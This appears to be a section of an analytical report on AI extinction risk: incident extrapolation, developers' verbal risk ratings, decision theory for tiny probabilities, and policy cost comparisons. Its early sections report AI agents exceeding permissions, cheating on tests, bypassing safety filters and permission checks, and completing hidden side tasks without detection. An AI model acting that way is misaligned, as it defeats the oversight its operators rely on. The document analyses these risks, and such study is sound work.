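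### When small accidents predict large ones

Earthquakes, like asteroid impacts, become rarer with size in a regular pattern. They are roughly ten times rarer at each step up the magnitude scale, so seismologists can estimate how often a region will have a large earthquake from how often it has small ones, even if nobody there remembers a large one. If AI incidents followed such a pattern, researchers could estimate the rate of disasters from the rate of small accidents.

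Seismologists can rely on the pattern because small and large earthquakes come from the same process, the sudden slipping of rock along a fault. This process changes little over decades, and instruments record nearly every earthquake above a certain size, so seismologists have thousands of events to fit a line to. Even then, the line can't be extended indefinitely, because the length of a fault limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce.

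AI incidents only partly meet the condition that small and large events come from a common process. A small breach and a much larger one might both begin with an agent exceeding its permissions when its overseers aren't watching, so frequent small breaches are a reason to expect bigger ones. But an agent can cheat on a test without being able or willing to kill billions of people. If extinction requires something that none of the smaller incidents involve, we can't infer its probability from how often they happen.

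Nobody has a complete count either. Anthropic first found three incidents in its records, then discovered in August that its search had missed a fourth, from January. It extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, ranging from security tests to ordinary training. Dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would understate how often models attack when they can, because the total includes tasks in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

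Public lists have the opposite problem of including things that aren't accidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about a company publishing a risk assessment. That may belong in a list of hazards, but counting entries to estimate how often AI goes wrong would make companies that publish more look more dangerous.

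The process that produces AI disasters also changes much faster than the movement of rock that produces earthquakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the lack of a big disaster is only weak evidence of safety while AI systems keep getting more capable. If the annual risk of a disaster started at 0.1% and doubled every year, there would be a 97% chance of getting through the first five years without one, but the risk in the sixth year would be 3.2%. Better security could reduce the risk just as quickly.

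For now, the record of AI incidents is more useful for finding out which safeguards fail than for extrapolating to the probability of extinction. FRI's forecasts of smaller AI disasters could eventually supply better data for the less severe end of such an extrapolation.

### What "low" and "very low" mean

AI developers rarely publish a probability of catastrophe for their own models, but Anthropic describes the level of risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) also treats that model's alignment risk as very low.

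Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report that raised the risk level for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis. Anthropic repeats the new level in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and attributes it to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also said its arguments "likely still support" the old level, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

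Raising a risk level because of uncertainty makes sense, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave, but the reader can't tell how large the increase was. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the estimate rose tenfold, which is more than the breach could justify under any of the likelihoods in the table above. If they meant 0.09% and 0.11%, the increase hardly matters.

A developer can also judge that a risk has risen and still describe it with the same word. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described a very low risk that was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The words are easy to confuse. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of another system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

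These ratings commit Anthropic to a ranking, but not to a probability that anyone could score. If it calls one model's risk low and another's very low, it can't then claim that the second is more dangerous. But ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove that "very low" was right, and a catastrophe wouldn't prove it wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

The measured frequencies in the Mythos 5.1 card are more informative, though they concern much less serious events. Anthropic's monitoring detected the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no goal of its own. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden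 side tasks without detection, so the monitoring may have missed some cases.

A very low risk from each model is compatible with a high p(doom). Hubinger, who co-wrote the internal review of the 2025 pilot report, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If companies released 20 powerful models a year for ten years, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. With a 0.01% chance for each model, it would be about 2%. Anthropic could reasonably call either per-model risk "very low", but only the 0.1% risk would support Hubinger's estimate.

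## How much weight a small probability deserves in a decision

If Hubinger, Pinker and the superforecasters all agreed that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, they could still disagree about what to do. One might want to halt AI development, another might want to spend a few billion dollars on research, and a third might think 1% is too small to act on. Even if the 1% figure were right, they could give it too much or too little weight.

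### Lives saved on average

The simplest approach is to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Gowers used the same multiplication to calculate that a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the probability would save an expected eight million lives. He counted only people alive now, so his figure doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

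A small reduction in the risk of extinction is easier to judge when its cost is compared with that of other ways to save lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million of the world's roughly eight billion people. Saving that many with bed nets would cost $40 billion at GiveWell's estimate, so a programme that really achieved the cut for less would save lives more cheaply.

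If future people count too, the numbers become much larger. In 2013 Nick Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

At about 600,000 deaths a year, malaria would take more than 160 years to kill 100 million people. Yet nobody could ever tell whether a project had lowered the risk by one millionth of a percentage point. Gowers and Bostrom use the same formula, but many people who accept Gowers's conclusion feel that there is a mistake in Bostrom's reasoning.

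### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. A modern version, *Pascal's mugging*, works with a finite reward. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, describes a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. If you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, his offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average. If you think the chance is lower, he can make up the difference by promising more days.

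A government that spent heavily on every catastrophe it couldn't rule out would be like someone who pays Pascal's mugger. It would have to prepare for the alien invasions that Narayanan and Kapoor mention as well as for AI. Bostrom's calculation is open to this objection because it multiplies an enormous number by a probability that nobody can measure. The objection doesn't apply to an argument that starts from Hubinger's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that estimate, but they write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that 10% over a few decades "would obviously be high enough" to make the issue a top priority.

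Even 1% is not tiny by everyday standards. Most homeowners insure against fire, though far fewer than 1% of houses burn down each year. If 1% of flights crashed, there would be around a thousand crashes a day, and hardly anyone would fly.

People sometimes ignore a 1% risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, cites an experiment in which people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In other experiments, people gave too much weight to rare events they read about. Intuition is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a 1% risk should count.

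### The chance of making a difference

Someone can accept that the risk of extinction is 1% and still doubt that their own efforts matter. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians together lower the risk by Gowers's 0.1 percentage points, an average of one in a million each. Each mathematician then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives Kosonen's estimate that donating $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction this century by about one in 10 billion. On average, that would save 0.8 lives among people alive today, compared with 2.5 if the money were spent on bed nets. She calculates that AI safety does better if future people count and humanity survives for at least another 265 years. Her estimate assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. If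 the chance is 1% and the money reduces it by the same fraction, the donation saves eight lives on average, which is more than bed nets would save, even without counting future people.

Kosonen considers this the best of three arguments that people who ignore tiny probabilities can make against working on existential risk. She replies with an example in which 100,000 interceptors could be launched at an asteroid, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them are launched, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. But if launching has a small cost and the person in charge of each interceptor ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

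A commenter on the summary objected that people can choose only their own actions, so if one person's launch almost certainly won't matter, the fact that 100,000 launches would matter gives that person no reason to act. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities but still wants the interceptors launched. It matters much less to a government that controls all the interceptors, because it is choosing between a 99.3% chance of success and none. Likewise, a government that funds a whole research programme is deciding about the programme's full 0.1 percentage points, rather than one mathematician's one-in-a-million share.

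### Should tiny chances count at all?

Wilkinson defends the view that even tiny probabilities should carry weight in a decision. This view, which he calls *Fanaticism*, holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure benefit.

He illustrates the view with a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. The money could buy bed nets that will certainly save one life, or it could fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic chooses the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

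Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to Fanaticism make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. The most common alternative says that extra value counts for less as the total grows, and that the total can never count for more than some limit. But then how much it matters to save a million people today could depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, because those lives already count towards the limit. A government would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding how much risk to take with AI, which seems absurd.

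Fanaticism has an equally absurd consequence, because a fanatic has to take the mugger's offer seriously. It also supports AI safety less than it first appears to. If a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite benefit, the fanatic should look for whatever offers the best chance of one, which might be the exotic matter or a religion. The 8 billion people alive today would hardly affect the decision.

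Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, instead recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once. Choosing the option with the highest expected value works well for an insurer with a million policies, because good and bad luck average out. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-quadrillion chance will almost certainly die without benefiting from it. Wilkinson replies that this argument makes more sense for personal choices than for moral ones, because billions of people make choices, and luck averages out over enough choices.

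Monton's first difficulty is where to set the threshold below which a probability can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignored. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same century, chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself but thinks others may reasonably choose differently. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, so none of them would justify ignoring AI extinction. But a mathematician who lowers the risk by one in a million would be wasting her time by Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, though not by Monton's.

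A deeper problem is that anyone can push a risk below the threshold by describing it in more detail. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, spread evenly over the next century. The chance that it happens between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is only about 1 in 9 million. The same is true of every other hour, so a follower of Buffon who considered one hour at a time would ignore the whole 10%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests adding up neighbouring possibilities before deciding what to ignore. This is sensible, but it requires a rule for how much to add up. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

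Ignoring a possibility can also distort decisions about other things. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who gives a possibility zero probability won't bet on it, however good the terms. They would see no reason to accept even a free lottery ticket if they treated its tiny chance of winning as zero.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows why it is hard to find a comfortable position between the two. Suppose you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and keeps making offers that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, you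 have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die.

Each trade looked good, but the whole series was a disaster. There are three ways out:

- You can accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call *reckless*.
- You can refuse some trade along the way, which they call *timid*, because at that point no increase in the prize, however vast, would make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.
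- You can say that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible but don't claim to have a solution. Some philosophers are still trying to defend a position that avoids fanatical choices, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* is one such attempt.

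A government can decide what to do about a 1% risk to people alive today without settling this. The paradox arises only when prizes grow without limit and probabilities shrink towards zero. Eight billion lives is a finite number, and both the reckless and followers of Buffon would give great weight to a 1% chance of losing them all. The timid would too, unless they set the limit on value so low that 8 billion deaths hardly counted. The philosophical dispute matters most when the argument relies on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, or when one person's efforts have only a tiny chance of success.

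### When a higher risk makes prevention less valuable

People who put the risk of extinction very high often think that this makes preventing it overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that it can have the opposite effect. He starts with a simple model, developed by Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then:

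V = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone halves this century's risk but can't affect the risk in later centuries. If the risk was 20%, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries on average, this one plus the four expected after it, so the benefit is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk was 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but survival is now worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. Eliminating this century's risk is worth at most one century, whatever the risk was.

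If people can lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism about the risk makes lowering it less valuable. A cut of one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%, because the people it saves would soon face another 20% risk.

Thorstad also considers futures in which life gets better or the population grows, so that later centuries are worth more. The benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size, measured in centuries like the present one, becomes:

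| Risk per century | Value stays the same | Value grows steadily (the 10th century is worth 10) | Value grows faster (the 10th century is worth 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth makes prevention more valuable, but it helps optimists about the risk far more than pessimists.

This result depends on the risk staying the same forever. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk will fall very low. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a fall, including growing wisdom, rising spending on safety as societies get richer,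 and settlements on other planets, but finds none convincing. Settling Mars, for example, might not protect anyone from a hostile AI.

Commenters under Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad (2022) objected that the paper barely covers the main reason people believe in a time of perils, which is AI. If people build a superintelligent system that does what they want, it might protect them from every other danger. Thorstad explicitly limited his conclusion to arguments that don't appeal to AI. Another commenter thought it was reasonable to leave AI out, because the idea of a godlike AI that permanently fixes everything is unproven. Anyone who uses this idea to argue that AI safety is overwhelmingly important has to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous now and that it will make the world extremely safe if people get it right. These beliefs are compatible, but the second needs as much evidence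 as the first.

*Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. Thorstad starts with Bostrom's reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million. Humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years, which is ten million centuries, reaches one in 100 million only if the risk is below about two in a million per century. If the risk is now 20% per century, people would have to cut it by a factor of about 100,000 and keep it that low for all ten million centuries. A reduction in cumulative risk that seems negligible can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk of each period, and people alive today have little control over the risk in the year 500,000.

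A defender of Bostrom can reply that the calculation works if nearly all the danger is in the present. If humanity would be safe for a billion years after this century, lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million would add almost that much to humanity's chance of a long future. So this argument also depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

Thorstad also challenges an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of lowering the risk of extinction from biological threats. They considered a $250 billion programme that lowers this risk by 1% of its size, and assumed that people would otherwise survive for a million years. In one of their three models, the programme cost between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life saved. Thorstad added a *background risk* from everything else that could cause extinction. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between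 $12,500 and $625,000, and if the programme lowers the risk only in this century, to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life.

This objection matters less for AI if AI is the main danger. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century and AI accounts for 19 of those points. Permanently removing the risk from AI would raise the value of the future from four centuries to 99. If AI accounted for only one point, removing its risk would add about a quarter of a century. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest threat can therefore accept Thorstad's point about background risk and still conclude that people should work on AI first and pandemics second.

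Thorstad adds that many estimates overstate how many people there will be. *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum summary of his paper, notes that most demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100. On one projection, no more than about 30 billion more people will be born, even with fairly optimistic birth rates. Adding them to the people alive today would raise Gowers's figure from eight million lives to nearly 40 million, still far below Bostrom's numbers.

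*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad that nobody should be confident the risk will stay high. It quotes Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Uncertainty about the risk matters because the safest futures are the longest, so they raise the average. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 years at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower. Using the average risk of 0.055% would give only about 1,800 years.

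This is a good reason not to rely on a model with one fixed risk. But as the possible futures become longer and less likely, the average depends increasingly on them. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future. Even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of such a future would outweigh everyone alive today. Anyone who defends the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction in this way must either give a good reason to think the long future is reasonably likely or accept Fanaticism.

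None of this affects Gowers's figure of eight million, because those people are already alive. Thorstad accepts that lowering the risk of extinction may be valuable and objects only to the claim that its value is astronomical.

### How engineers set limits

Safety regulators often set a maximum acceptable probability for a failure in advance, and make it lower for worse failures. They rarely calculate the value of the distant future. Aviation regulators allow a fault that makes the crew's work much harder about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people once in 10 million, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion. For nuclear reactors, American regulators have used a benchmark of one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of operation.

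Britain's Health and Safety Executive has guidelines for how much risk an industry may impose on any one person. It regards a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that members of the public should have to tolerate, and less than 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, companies have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also part of each person's own risk of death. Spread over ten years, the three probabilities compare with these guidelines as follows:

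| Chance of extinction in ten years | Each person's risk per year | Compared with the British guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable only if further reductions are impractical |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the maximum |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 | about 100 times the maximum |

An AI company that accepted Hubinger's estimate could not justify its work under rules that apply to an ordinary chemical plant. Even if it put the probability at 0.01%, those rules would require it to look for practical ways to reduce the risk.

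These guidelines are too lenient in one respect, because they count human extinction as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The Netherlands has used a guideline for industrial sites that allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and those with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 10²³ per year, which no human activity could be shown to meet. The guideline wasn't designed for extinction risks, and this result shows that it is little help in setting a limit for them.

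Murray and colleagues want similar limits for AI, but these would be hard to apply in practice. An aircraft manufacturer can test parts and count failures, while an AI company has no accepted way to show that its model has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies therefore mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Testers can check for these abilities, but someone still has to decide which ones would make the risk too high. A regulator could set the tolerable risk first, choose ability thresholds that seem to keep the risk below it, and then test for the abilities. The risk estimate would still be uncertain, but people could see and criticise the risk limit that the thresholds are based on.

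### One policy at three probabilities

Kosonen's calculation assumes that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its size, for example from 1% to 0.99%. It is useful to compare this research programme with a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the halt costs $20 trillion, or about a sixth of the world's yearly output, and cuts the risk in half. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the cost of each life saved would be:

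| Chance of extinction from AI | $1 billion research programme | $20 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $50 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $50,000 |

American agencies commonly consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs less than about $10 million per death prevented. By that standard, the research is worth paying for at all three probabilities, and even at a risk of 1 in 800,000. The halt is too expensive at 0.01% but becomes worthwhile at about 0.05%, so it is justified at 1% and 10%. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, at 0.38% and 3%, would therefore agree about both policies, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

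For a donor who could instead save a life with bed nets for $5,000, the research is worthwhile at 1% and 10% but not at 0.01%, and the halt isn't worthwhile at any of these probabilities. Poorer countries, which can't spend $10 million to prevent one death, would also be less willing to pay for the halt. The choice of benchmark can matter as much as whether the probability is 0.01% or 1%.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would change the answer too. If the risk is 0.01%, the research lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a million. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would refuse to pay for it, even though it would save 8,000 lives on average.

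The least certain number in the table is how much each policy lowers the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase it. If the halt has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half, it lowers the risk by only 10% on average, and each life saved costs five times as much. At a risk of 1%, that is $2.5 million, which still meets the American standard. But if the two chances are equal, the halt saves nobody on average, whatever the risk is, because a higher p(doom) increases the harm from a halt that backfires as much as the benefit from one that works.

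A halt would also forgo whatever good AI would otherwise have done. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try to weigh this loss against extinction by asking what a government that cared equally about everyone's welfare would choose. They find that it would pay a great deal to lower even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour if it couldn't eliminate the risk. This is mainly because extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. If unlimited wealth could make life at most 5% better, nobody should accept more than about a 4.8% chance of extinction to get it. The conclusion can fail if the benefits of wealth are assumed to grow without limit, because a sufficiently rich future can then justify almost any gamble. The paper also shows that people would pay to be safer, but not that safety research works.

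Two people with roughly the same p(doom) could reasonably disagree about whether to ban advanced AI. One might think there is a 50% chance that it arrives and a 50% chance that it then takes over, with further steps bringing the overall risk to about 19%. Another might be certain that it will arrive but think a takeover fairly unlikely, and also reach about 20%. The first person thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI would not arrive even without a ban, in which case the ban would prevent nothing. The second is certain that a ban would give up the benefits of advanced AI.

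Cheap measures avoid much of this disagreement because they are worth their cost whether the probability is 0.01%, 1% or 10%. A rule that companies must report serious AI accidents would cost little, and the reports might show which of the three probabilities is closest to the truth. Better security for the most capable models would protect their owners from theft even if extinction were impossible. Preparing for pandemics would cost $1–2 per person per year, or about $8–16 billion worldwide, and the threat from natural viruses alone may justify it. But these measures might not be enough if the probability is 10%, because the halt would then save 400 million lives on average if it worked as assumed.
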